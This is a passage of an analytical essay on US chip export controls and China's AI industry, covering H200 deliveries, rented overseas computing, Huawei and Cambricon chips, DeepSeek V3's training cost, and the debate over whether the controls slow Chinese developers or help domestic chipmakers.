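Until the new US rules of November 2026, most Chinese companies could lawfully rent computing power if the chips stayed outside China and the customer and use were not otherwise restricted. Semafor's 2025 account of Chinese companies training models in South-East Asia and the ChinaTalk commentary agree on this point. The commentator says the Chinese reaction to Trump's H200 decision was muted because the top developers had been using the best available chips through cloud providers for quite a while.

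Access to computing is therefore a better measure than chip imports. By August 2026, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia's H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*, which also reports that Beijing wanted the hardware kept in Hong Kong. The two deliveries covered about 1% of the roughly two million H200s that Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered in January. Only a company with a large rented cluster, such as one in Malaysia, could wait for the rest.

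Both Chinese and US policy contributed to the shortage that Kok and colleagues reported in November 2026. Beijing was still holding back the H200s stockpiled in Hong Kong, which helped keep chips scarce on the mainland, while the new US rules threatened capacity abroad.

### Huawei's chips and DeepSeek's move

DeepSeek released its V4 model in late April 2026. Huawei was among the first chipmakers to support it, as Minxiao Chang reported in the South China Morning Post, and other Chinese chipmakers rushed to follow. Semafor reports that some of China's biggest technology companies scrambled for Huawei chips after a new model suggested how well the chips could perform. A government-backed laboratory in Hong Kong planned a V4-based model that can run entirely on Chinese chips.

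This is real progress, mainly in inference. Engineers can adapt a finished model to a new chip by rewriting the software that runs it. Training is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results for weeks with few failures, and the reported R2 attempt failed during training. DeepSeek also hadn't given up on Nvidia. In January 2026 it received Chinese approval to buy H200s, with conditions still pending, according to DIGITIMES (2026).

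Chinese chipmakers are selling more. Cambricon, one of Huawei's domestic rivals, reported that its profit rose 185% in the first quarter of 2026, according to Xinmei Shen in the South China Morning Post. But the government is steering buyers away from Nvidia, so higher sales don't show that customers would choose Chinese chips in an open market.

### Models that need less computing

DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, is the usual example of efficiency beating the controls. The company's technical paper gives the computing time for training as 2.788 million GPU-hours on H800s, and assumes a rental price of $2 an hour:

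2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

Pre-training, in which the model learns from a large body of text, took 2.664 million of the 2.788 million chip-hours. Extending the length of text it could handle took 119,000, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so the whole run would have lasted about 57 days (2,788,000 ÷ 2,048 ≈ 1,361 hours).

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which cuts the arithmetic to about an eighteenth of what a model using all of them would need. The engineers also saved computing by doing much of the calculation with 8-bit numbers and by having the chips calculate while data moved across the H800's slowed links.

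The $5.576 million is the cost of one successful run at an assumed price. DeepSeek's paper explicitly excludes earlier research and smaller experiments from that figure, which also omits salaries, data collection and the cluster itself. Patel said in 2024 that the H20 sold for half the price of an H100, which implies about $27,600 for an H100. At that price, 2,048 chips would cost about $57 million before servers and networking, or about ten times the $5.576 million.

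V3 is also weak evidence that the controls failed. It was trained on H800s, which had the H100's full arithmetic speed and were legal to sell under the 2022 rule. Training it on the same number of H20s, which have about 15% of that speed, could have taken more than a year. Efficient methods also help companies with more chips, which can apply them to larger models.

### Do the controls hold China back or speed up its chipmakers?

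People who think the controls work point to the shortages. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. *In taking H200 chips, Beijing balances self-reliance goals with AI growth*, by MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes signs that domestic chips cannot keep pace with computing needs. Liang's remark carries some weight because founders rarely publicize their companies' weaknesses, though a Chinese founder might also hope that such complaints would help end the embargo.

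The opposing view is that the bans created customers for Chinese chipmakers that would otherwise have had few. Huang has argued this for years, and has obvious commercial reasons to do so. A delegate from a Chinese GPU company was more candid in 2022, telling the South China Morning Post that domestic suppliers would not have much chance with clients already using Nvidia chips. A December 2025 editorial in the newspaper, listed in its AMD feed, went further, concluding that the US could not slow China's technology with or without curbs.

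Much of the argument is about what would happen if China could buy chips freely. Caixin Global's *Beijing's H200 Chip Dilemma* (2025) says imports would help AI companies but could harm domestic chips and software. Emerging Technology Observatory's *Acceleration or Autonomy* follows the same debate within China. Counterpoint Research's *NVIDIA GPUs Fit into China AI Chip Self sufficiency Plan* predicts nearly the opposite for chipmakers, saying that legal access to the H200 would push them to improve by giving them a real product to beat. If both bans and sales speed up the development of local chips, the growth of Huawei and Cambricon doesn't show whether the bans were a mistake.

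Caixin's trade-off fits the evidence better. Beijing has acted as if it believed in that trade-off, holding back chips that its own companies wanted. The controls have made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers now, while also giving domestic chipmakers sales that may help them catch up later. How long that would take matters a great deal, but the price reports and executives' forecasts can't establish it.

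Chen's choice of sources favours the view that the controls encourage China to replace foreign chips with its own. The September 2025 article prominently features an investor impressed by Huawei and analysts who saw fresh momentum for self-sufficiency. Chen's traceable articles give no similar prominence to developers short of chips or to defenders of the controls. This is partly because companies like to publicise new products and seldom discuss on the record what they can't buy.
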